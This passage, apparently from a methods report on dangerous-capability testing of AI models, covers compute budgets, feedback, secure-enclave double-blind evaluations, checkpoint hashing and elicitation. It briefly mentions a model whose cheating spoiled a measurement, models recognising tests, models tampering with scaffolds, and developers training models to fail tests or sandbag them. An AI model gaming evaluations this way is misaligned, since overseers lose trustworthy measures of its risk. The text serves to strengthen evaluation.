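The clear counterexample is HealthBench, where every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The models had no tools on HealthBench and little to check their answers against. But they had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either, and extra compute still raised their scores by almost 12 points. An evaluator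 writing a test of biological knowledge shouldn't assume that a small budget is enough just because the questions need only written answers.

A model's score can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably stopped improving because it couldn't do the remaining steps, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of them. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than their successors. An evaluator who used GPT-5 to choose the compute cap would have set it where that model's score stopped rising, and so cut off the later models before their scores levelled off.

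The team compared results task by task to find out what had improved between generations. Newer models solved more tasks on all six tests in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. They were more reliable on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Evaluators can't count on a better model needing a smaller budget, because much of its advantage comes from solving harder tasks that use more tokens.

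### Telling the model whether it is right

McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts at every task on the five main tests under each of two conditions. In the first, the model received only confirmation that the program had saved its answer. In the second, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, the answer's score, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

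With feedback, a model no longer has to recognise a good answer by itself. It can try one idea after another until something works, so the test measures its ability to search with a reliable checker. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model would be right by its fourth try just by eliminating wrong answers. The team removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

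On the remaining questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. The other three tests showed no significant difference in how often models eventually succeeded.

The scoring was generous even in the condition without feedback, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

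Whether the model gets feedback during a test should depend on the threat. A hacker who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, so feedback is realistic in a hacking test. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to learn that a step was wrong, so a test that corrects the model immediately would overstate how much the model helps. In a blind test, the evaluator has to build any feedback into the scoring program and state in the plan which answer counts.

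### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 100 million tokens for a task can give them all to one attempt or divide them among ten. With ten shorter attempts, a bad start in one matters less, but all ten may run out of tokens before the model reaches the hard part.

McFadyen and colleagues compared several short attempts with one long attempt, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. The threshold was 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models generally gained least from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with one long attempt.

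In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which an attempt is no longer worth extending. They gave four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. They rated the best solution so far using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

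Independent attempts provide a yardstick. Suppose one group makes n attempts and another makes m, all equally good. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it comes from the first group are n to m. In Elo points, that group's lead is:

400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many fresh attempts therefore add 400 points. At small budgets, several agents gained more than this from using ten times as many tokens within one attempt, but at the largest budgets all of them gained less on average. On one packing problem, three medium-length attempts beat one long attempt by 264 points (winning about 82 percent of comparisons) and ten short attempts by 355 points.

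These were optimisation problems, where every small improvement counts and a program can pick the best result. In a hacking test with a single goal, a half-finished attempt may be worth nothing. An evaluator who can't watch the model should first make each attempt long enough to finish the task, then use the remaining compute for repeat attempts.

### Estimating a cap from human time

Evaluators can estimate how much compute a test needs without running any model if they know how long the task takes a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that if one task takes a person twice as long as another, it will also take a model roughly twice the compute, until the model nears the limit of its ability and extra compute starts to help less. Redwood illustrated this with invented data, so the argument needs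 checking against real results.

If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and the need grows in proportion to the task's length, a 20-hour task needs 40 million. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The 40 million figure is therefore about right for the success that used the fewest tokens, but it leaves little room for a model that makes mistakes.

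Other results from the range suggest setting a larger budget. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and was still making progress near the cap. A 40-million-token cap might have been enough to show that the attack was possible, but it would probably have understated how often the model succeeded.

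The need may also grow faster than human time. AISI fitted a power law to its data on the cheapest successes and reports an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, without stating which variable it fitted to which. This matters a great deal for long tasks:

| Relationship | Tokens for a 20-hour task, if one hour needs 2 million |
|---|---|
| Tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 | 16 million |
| Tokens grow in proportion to human time | 40 million |
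| Human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 | 144 million |

AISI's rounded figures fit the bottom row best. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and token use grows about 1,000-fold. The top row implies an 18-fold increase in tokens, and the bottom row about 350-fold. The figures are too loose to establish which row is right, but they make the 16-million estimate look much too low, as does the 30-million minimum on The Last Ones.

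The time horizons also suggest that the required budget grows faster than task length. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, lengthened the 80 percent horizon only sevenfold. If that pattern continued, a model would need about 87 million tokens to reach a 20-hour horizon. This is more than double the proportional estimate, partly because the 80 percent horizon requires success four times out of five, while AISI's power law describes the fewest tokens used in any observed success.

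Evaluators can therefore treat the proportional figure as a minimum and set the cap at three or four times that amount, or 120 to 160 million tokens for a 20-hour task. The method has been tested only on hacking and software tasks, which varied widely around the trend. It is also no more accurate than the human timings it relies on, which for long tasks are often experts' guesses.

### Running a range of budgets

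Any single cap may be wrong, but an evaluator can measure performance at many caps with one set of runs. Each attempt runs to the highest cap the evaluator can pay for, and the software records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. A script can then calculate what the score would have been at any lower cap.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this with spending limits on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of them within $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent within $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved most of its tasks below the lower limit, so a higher limit could add little to its score. On a different kind of task, investigating a past break-in, doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt, so its score would have been zero at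 any budget.

The recalculation works only if the model would have behaved the same way under a lower cap. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell the agents their budget. METR (2026) points out in a review of capability metrics that an agent that is told its budget may plan differently, just as a person works differently with a day than with a week. METR thinks evaluators should ideally disclose the budget, but says nobody knows how large the effect is. In a blind test, hiding the budget greatly reduces the compute needed to obtain the full curve. A few extra attempts with a stated budget would show whether the model does better when it can plan.

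The evaluator also needs to know which attempts hit the cap. In McFadyen and colleagues' TerminalBench runs with feedback, about 39 percent of failed attempts ended because they ran out of tokens. Most of the others ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which extra tokens are less likely to fix.

Hitting the cap doesn't prove that the cap caused the failure, since a model stuck in a loop will use up any budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint exercise by several countries' AI institutes, advises evaluators to prevent such loops. Evaluators can also check when the model's successes came. If all of them came in the first tenth of the budget, a higher cap would probably add few more. If many came just before the end, the cap was probably too low.

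Limits on time or steps can cut an attempt short in the same way. If the model processes a history of 100,000 tokens at each step, a limit of 250 steps stops it after about 25 million tokens, even if the official budget is 100 million. The plan should set these limits high enough that the token cap takes effect first, and the software should record which limit ended each attempt.

Large token budgets cost less than one might expect. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Longer tasks cost more, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

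Evaluators can save money by running fewer repeats where the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public tests of maths, science and writing, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a single rare success may be the most important result of a dangerous capability test. Since the stopping rule is automatic, the evaluator can set it in advance.

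A score at a low budget can still be useful. The AI Security Institute keeps its 2.5-million cap to compare models over time, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. A curve includes that score along with those at other budgets. Readers can find the success rate at the budget they expect an attacker to have, or the budget at which success becomes likely. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, they know that the final score is a minimum.

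The report should also say what counted towards the budget, because some tests count only the text a model writes while others include everything it rereads. Evaluators often leave out such details. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources and found that 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit, so readers couldn't tell whether a failed attempt had run out of budget.

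## Running the tests when the evaluator cannot touch the model

Once the evaluator has finalized the tasks, prompts, scaffold and budget, the developer's staff can run the test on the target model and send back the results. The evaluator can also run it through an API, without holding the weights. Or both sides can send their confidential material into a secure enclave, which runs the test without showing either side's secrets to the other.

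| | Developer runs the test | Evaluator uses an API | Both use an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns the questions | The developer | The developer receives them but may promise not to keep them | Only the evaluator |
| Who can change the set-up after a failed run | The developer, at the evaluator's request | The evaluator | The evaluator, once the developer approves the new code |
| What comes back | Whatever the developer agreed to send, from a single score to full transcripts | Every reply, and sometimes the model's raw reasoning | Whatever both sides agreed to release |

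### When the developer runs the test

This arrangement is the easiest for developers to accept, because the model stays on their ordinary systems and no outsider queries it. The evaluator sends a package containing the tasks, the scaffold, the scoring program and written instructions, and waits for the results.

The developer's engineers have to fix anything that goes wrong during the tests. An engineer repairing a crashed scaffold might also reword a prompt without telling anyone. The instructions should list the repairs that staff may make alone, such as restarting a server, and the changes that need the evaluator's consent, such as any change to the prompts, tools or budget. If the developer won't release transcripts, the evaluator should at least ask for counts of crashes, refusals, malformed replies and attempts that ran out of budget.

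The evaluator also needs to know the settings. Every score should come with a record like the one in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026), though that paper covers general abilities rather than dangerous ones. Google ran the model itself and lists the exact model identifier, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the number of attempts behind each score. An evaluator could use this record to spot a run at the wrong reasoning setting, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 45 points on the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold.

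It is harder to find out how many times the developer ran the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory that privately tried 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the best. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous capability test could run it many times and report only the lowest result. If a model's true success rate is 30 percent and each run has 50 tasks, the lowest of 27 runs would average about 17 percent by chance alone. The agreement should require the developer to report every run, including any it abandoned.

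Outside evaluators already base some conclusions on results that developers supply. When cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was reasonable, since a big leap would probably have shown up in those scores, but it meant that some of the evidence came from the model's own developer.

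### When the evaluator uses an API

An API lets evaluators run the test themselves, read each reply and fix a broken tool the same day. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 this way for 10 business days, half the European benchmark, using five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that external testing was consistent with the company's own finding that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers.

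Even when evaluators have API access, the developer can influence what the public learns. METR drafted its summary of the Opus 5.5 results, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR then approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR writes that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under any arrangement, evaluators should settle publication rights before testing starts, because the developer will have more reason to object once it knows the score.

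### Keeping the questions secret

Questions sent through an API normally reach the developer in readable form, so they could leak into a later model's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of it. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they tested. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

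Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it doesn't cause false negatives. But a developer that knows the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them, and its low score then wouldn't show whether it could do similar tasks. Keeping the questions secret protects against both problems and stops hazardous questions from spreading.

Evaluators usually protect their questions with a contract that forbids the developer from logging them. Writing on Google's behalf in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such safeguards have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. Neither they nor Trask and colleagues name a case in which a developer broke such a contract. They argue for stronger protection because questions could still leak by accident.

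A neutral body could also hold the questions and run the tests. NIST has a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. But the developer of a leading model would have to trust the neutral body with the weights, which most developers want to avoid.

### How a secure enclave works

Whoever operates a computer can normally read everything in its memory and lie about which program it ran. A secure enclave is designed to prevent both. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key never leaves the hardware, so even the cloud company's administrators see only encrypted data.

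The enclave uses attestation to prove which program ran. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one character of the program changes. The processor signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. An outsider can compare the signed hashes with those of the agreed software. The outsider also supplies a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

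A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want the enclave's software to be open source and to compile to exactly the same file every time, so that anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed, and assume that it won't conspire with the cloud company against them.

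### A double-blind evaluation step by step

An enclave protects its users from whoever operates the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer and evaluator also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with private data:

1. The developer provides a mock interface, and the evaluator uses it to write code that fits the model's format. They can skip this if the model has a standard interface.
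2. One side starts the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks that the enclave is running the agreed software.
4. Each side uploads its material through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the questions and the testing code.
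5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand. They then shut it down.

The code may contain trade secrets too, so either side can black out parts of it before the other reads it. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The reviewer can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak anything, without learning exactly what it does.

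### The pilots

OpenMined's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute was tiny. It ran GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset that stood in for the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Trask and colleagues reported at the time that moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the test.

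In August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. These prompts had been held in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

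AVERI's staff, however, decrypted and judged the responses. In the pilot, they could see the model's behaviour but not its weights. An enclave can therefore give the evaluator more than a score. If the developer agrees, the evaluator can read every transcript while the developer reads none, the opposite of what usually happens when a developer runs the test.

*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores, so it doesn't show whether Gemini performed as well in the enclave as on Google's ordinary servers. The prompts tested whether the model would give harmful responses, on subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm, rather than whether it could carry out an attack. A hacking test needs a scaffold, a network of target machines and often hundreds of steps, and the pilot included none of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models will need clusters of chips, which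 Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

The American government's testing body, CAISI, agreed in March to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement doesn't commit any developer to using confidential evaluations.

### What the pilot could not guarantee

The Gemini pilot did not fully meet its own standards. Google used proprietary code to run the model, and the reviewers couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. Replacing that code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted the compromise. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild identical copies of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.

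Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves are useful because people may not trust the cloud company, but here that company, Google, also owned the model under test. A more sceptical evaluator could ask to use another company's cloud and verification service. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

Everyone who wrote *Double Blind Evals* belongs to an organisation that took part. An outside security audit might have found more problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the enclaves WhatsApp uses to run AI models privately, which found 28 issues, eight of them severe. One was that the system loaded some configuration files after computing the hash. A malicious employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used these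 files to load harmful code without changing the hash. Evaluators should therefore ask which files the attestation covers and who has audited the rest.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could make hacking tests safer, because a model that tampered with its scaffold would change the hash, which would stop the run. This would work only if the enclave kept checking its software during the run, since a hash computed only at loading can't reveal later changes.

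### What each revision costs

Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs, which the enclave raises by less than 5 percent. Whenever the evaluator fixes something, such as a broken tool, the developer has to read and approve the new code before it can run. With an API, the evaluator could make the repair and rerun the test without waiting for approval.

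If each round takes *r* days for repairs and running the tests, plus *a* days for approval, a testing window of *T* days allows about *T* / (*a* + *r*) rounds. When repairs and running take one day, an evaluator with ten days gets ten rounds through an API with no approval step, five if approval takes a day, and two if it takes four days. In a three-day window, a one-day approval allows only one complete round.

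Those approval times are invented. In the 2024 pilot, everything except the transfer and run took about 27 minutes, and ten rounds at that speed would take four and a half hours. But the pilot used a trivial program, and all the reviewers were on a call. An agent scaffold with thousands of lines of code would take much longer to review, especially if the developer's security team were busy with a launch.

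Evaluators can avoid some approvals by deciding in advance what they may need to change. In 2024, both sides approved the code without seeing the confidential data it would use. An evaluator could therefore put the prompts, token budgets and lists of acceptable answers in private data files, and change them without changing the program. The developer wouldn't have to review new code each time, though it might still want to approve each run, since someone who can send unlimited prompts and read the replies can learn a lot about a model.

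The approved program can also make some choices itself. A script that tries four prompts on spare tasks and keeps the best one needs only one approval, as does a rule for having the model resend a malformed reply.

If the developer offers both API and enclave access, the evaluator can debug the scaffold through the API on practice tasks that don't need to stay secret, then run the secret tasks in the enclave. Running a few practice tasks in both places would show whether the model behaves the same way in each.

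An evaluator who must choose between the API and the enclave should usually choose the API, because a broken tool is more likely than a leaked question to cause a false negative, and broken tools are much easier to fix through the API. The enclave is better when the questions are hazardous or must stay secret for testing future models.

### Looking inside the model from an enclave

An enclave could also let evaluators study a model's internal states without giving them the weights. These states may reveal things the model's replies don't. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics chips in an enclave. A tool from the UK institute, vllm-lens, copied out the model's internal states as it worked. The enclave added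 33 percent to the running time, compared with about 7 percent when the model ran normally.

The main reason is that the tool turns off a shortcut. Normally, the system records the instructions for producing a token and replays them with a single command. The tool can't copy anything during a replay, so the main processor has to send the graphics chips hundreds of separate instructions for each token. In an enclave, encryption slows all this communication. McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the effects in another set of timings, in which the enclave cost slightly more:

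| Set-up | Time outside an enclave | Time in an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Shortcut off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Shortcut off, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The full set-up takes nearly five times as long as running the model normally outside an enclave (2.168 / 0.445), mostly because the shortcut is off. The 38 percent delay only compares the tool in an enclave with the same tool outside one, so an evaluator who plans for that delay will run out of time. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave platform, suggest turning the shortcut off only for the layers under study. Until someone builds that, an evaluator with a short window could record internal states on just a few tasks.

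### Checking which model ran

Evaluators also need to know whether they tested the model people will use. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, and may keep training a model after outside testing begins. In its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, while a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10.

With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, the newer one would do at least this well about 18 percent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

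The two versions shared a name, which caused confusion. Epoch AI reports that the early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, and that some people who were unimpressed by Mythos Preview were talking about that version. The organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users, received the other, much stronger version.

To avoid this, evaluators can ask for the checkpoint's date and identifier and a hash of its weights, then compare that hash with the released model's if the developer later provides it. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, because a tiny correction and a month of extra training both produce a completely different hash. If the hashes differ, evaluators should rerun a sample of tasks, including some that the earlier version narrowly failed.

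A developer could still supply the hash of one model while running another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that prevents this by having an enclave compute the hashes. The prototype produces a signed record, to be published in a public log, that links the score to hashes of the model, the testing code and the questions. Customers would then use the model through another enclave, which would stop if the model's hash didn't match the record.

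Without such a link to the model in use, an enclave shows only that a particular file ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that enclaves let auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if auditors have a trustworthy hash of the released model to compare them against.

The prototype is too slow for agent tests because its enclave had no graphics chip. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at 1.84 tokens per second. Producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with about 8 minutes and 12 cents on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Newer enclaves, such as the one in the Gemini pilot, include graphics chips and avoid most of the extra time and expense.

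### Checking how the model was served

A test can use the right weights and still understate the model's capabilities if the developer runs it badly. For example, the developer might store the weights less precisely to save memory, limit how much text the model can read, or cut off long replies.

In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, a broad academic exam, while a more precise version scored 58.9 percent. Compression may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text. The scoring program couldn't read about a tenth of the compressed model's replies, and excluding them raised its score to 57.4 percent.

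Evaluators can check for changes in how the model is served by giving it the same large set of ordinary questions at the start and end of testing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in score from 58.9 to 51.4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, they would need almost 700 questions each time, treating the two sets of results as independent. The questions needn't be secret or dangerous, and short ones take little compute.

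If the developer served the model badly throughout, the scores would match and the check would not reveal the problem. Evaluators can repeat the questions on the public version after release, although a different score could also mean the developer changed the model. To catch the problem sooner, they can ask the developer for its own score on the same questions.

Some faults are easier to find in the logs. For each request, the software should record the model identifier, the length of the reply, the reason it ended, the time it took and any error. For instance, if many replies stop at exactly 4,096 tokens, someone has probably left an output limit in place. When the developer runs the test, the evaluator has to ask for these records in advance. In an enclave, they have to be part of the output that both sides approve, because the evaluator can't recover them after the enclave shuts down.

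## What evaluators gain from querying, iterating and fine-tuning

A test designed without access to the model depends on guesses about how the model interprets instructions, calls tools and formats its answers. Querying the model lets evaluators check those guesses, and iterating lets them correct the test. Fine-tuning lets them look for abilities that prompting alone does not bring out.

| Access | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
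|---|---|---|
| A few queries | Faults that affect most tasks, such as constant refusals or unreadable commands | Rarer faults |
| Transcripts with reasoning | Why an attempt failed | Whether a fix would lead to success |
| Repeated revision | How far the score rises once the faults are fixed | Abilities that none of the prompts brings out |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that earlier training suppressed | Why the score rose |
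| Internal states | Signs that the model recognises a test without writing so | What an ambiguous signal means |

### A few queries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends first trying two to five tasks by hand. If a fault spoils half of all tasks, five tasks picked at random have a 97 percent chance of including at least one spoiled task (1 − 0.5^5). If it spoils one task in twenty, the chance is only 23 percent.

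Evaluators with only a few queries should therefore look for problems that would ruin the whole test, such as the model refusing, the scaffold failing to read its commands, or long replies being cut off. The Network also suggests using these early results to check that the model does about as well as its developer reports, in case someone is running it incorrectly, though five tasks can reveal only a large error of that kind.

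### Reading the model's reasoning

Suppose a model stops halfway through an attack on a mock network. Its commands show where it stopped, and its reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting, may show why. It may have failed to find the flaw, or treated the next step as forbidden or the task as broken. The first is a real failure, but the evaluator can address the other two.

Evaluators also use a model's reasoning to make broader judgements. In November 2025 METR concluded that further development of models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk from the threats it was studying, provided that trends held. It based this conclusion on its test results, the model's reasoning and OpenAI's assertions about the model's training and elicitation. METR could read the reasoning itself but had to take OpenAI's assertions largely on trust.

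Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. According to the *o1 system card*, in 2024 OpenAI trained ChatGPT's summary-writing model to leave out disallowed content. In a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, that content may be what the evaluator needs to read. Evaluators should ask for the raw reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the raw reasoning may be incomplete, and OpenAI warned in the *o1 system card* that it might not be fully legible or faithful.

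### Sorting the failures

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) explain what to do about the failures that transcripts reveal. Evaluators divide their tasks into a development suite for practice and a held-out test set for the final score. They try to estimate what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work themselves.

They start by giving the model good tools and at least some fine-tuning in following instructions and using those tools. Then they run the development tasks and sort the failures into three groups:

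- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are refusals, instructions that the software cut short, and answers that the model submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical point, or lose track of something it read earlier.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that has been told to hurry may become careless.

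On the development suite, evaluators fix every spurious failure and do what they can about the real ones. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. Then they run the held-out tasks. There they count real failures as failures, but if a failure is spurious, they may repair the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success.

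How evaluators handle spurious failures can change the result greatly. Suppose a model solves 10 of 40 held-out tasks, a raw score of 25 percent, and 18 of its 30 failures are spurious. If the evaluators count all 18 as successes, the model scores 70 percent. If they repair the faults and rerun those 18 tasks, and the model solves half of them, it scores 47.5 percent. Rerunning gives the better estimate, because a model that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. METR's staff have said that a little effort was enough to fix about half of the failures they class as spurious with earlier models.

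The sorting leaves room for judgement, so METR adds checks. A bad habit counts as spurious only if an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction, such as always assuming that tasks are easier than they are. Evaluators write a short reason for each failed attempt, which an outsider can compare with the transcript. They must not use their discretion over reruns to lower the score, and METR treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming.

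METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

Someone preparing a blind test can still use the list of spurious failures, because many of them are common enough to prevent in advance. Models wait for approval that never comes, describe a solution instead of carrying it out, or abandon the task with most of the budget unused. A short fixed prompt can warn against all of these, but not against a new failure that only the target model shows.

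### Keeping practice apart from scoring

Evaluators who practise on the tasks they later score may fit the set-up to those tasks. A hint to look in the backup folder might solve three of them and be useless anywhere else. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap and refers readers to the UK institute's protocol for the details:

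| Set | Share of the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% | Revising prompts, settings and tools |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | The final score; nobody looks at it during tuning |

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for a pilot study, a baseline and a report of what didn't work as well as what did. Staff need the baseline to measure how much the elicitation added.

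The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for small tests. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks. After setting aside 3 for exploration and 28 for tuning, an evaluator has 9 left. If the model's true success rate is 50 percent, one attempt at each of those 9 gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 8 for all 40. A blind test needs no tuning tasks, so its estimate is more precise, though its set-up may be worse.

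How many tasks to set aside for tuning depends on how the evaluator plans to revise the test. A script that chooses between four fixed prompts needs only a few tuning tasks. People who rebuild a scaffold after reading transcripts need many more, because they have to see many different failures.

Too much tuning can also lower the final score, because a change that helped on the development tasks may hurt on new ones. METR therefore treats it as a warning when scores are much higher on the development suite than on the test set. It suggests also running a less heavily tuned version on the test set. If that version does better, the tuning has gone too far.

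### METR's week with o1-preview

Revision made a large difference when METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, which left only six days to test the latter before testing ended on 9 September.

In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. It made sensible plans and wrote good code in one go, but it struggled to use tools and to respond to what happened next. METR made slight changes to the scaffold, including a step that chose among several possible actions. With those changes, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

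The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. An evaluator who practised only on stand-in models would have had little reason to make those changes, and would have ranked o1-preview below models whose performance it could match.

METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. The model reasoned and planned well, and a small amount of work had already improved its results substantially. Many failures still looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limitations. METR expected a little fine-tuning or more computation to raise the score again.

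More resources might have narrowed the uncertainty. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) points out that METR had far fewer resources than the level described as conservative in its own example protocol. METR also had access to only an early version of the model for part of its work, and results from one version may not hold for another. In OpenAI's hacking tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7 percent of high-school-level puzzles within 12 attempts, and the final version solved 43.0 percent.

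Current models use tools far better than o1-preview did, so an evaluator today is unlikely to have the same problem. But new models are still tested with scaffolds that don't suit them, as GPT-6 Astra was on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

### What further work buys

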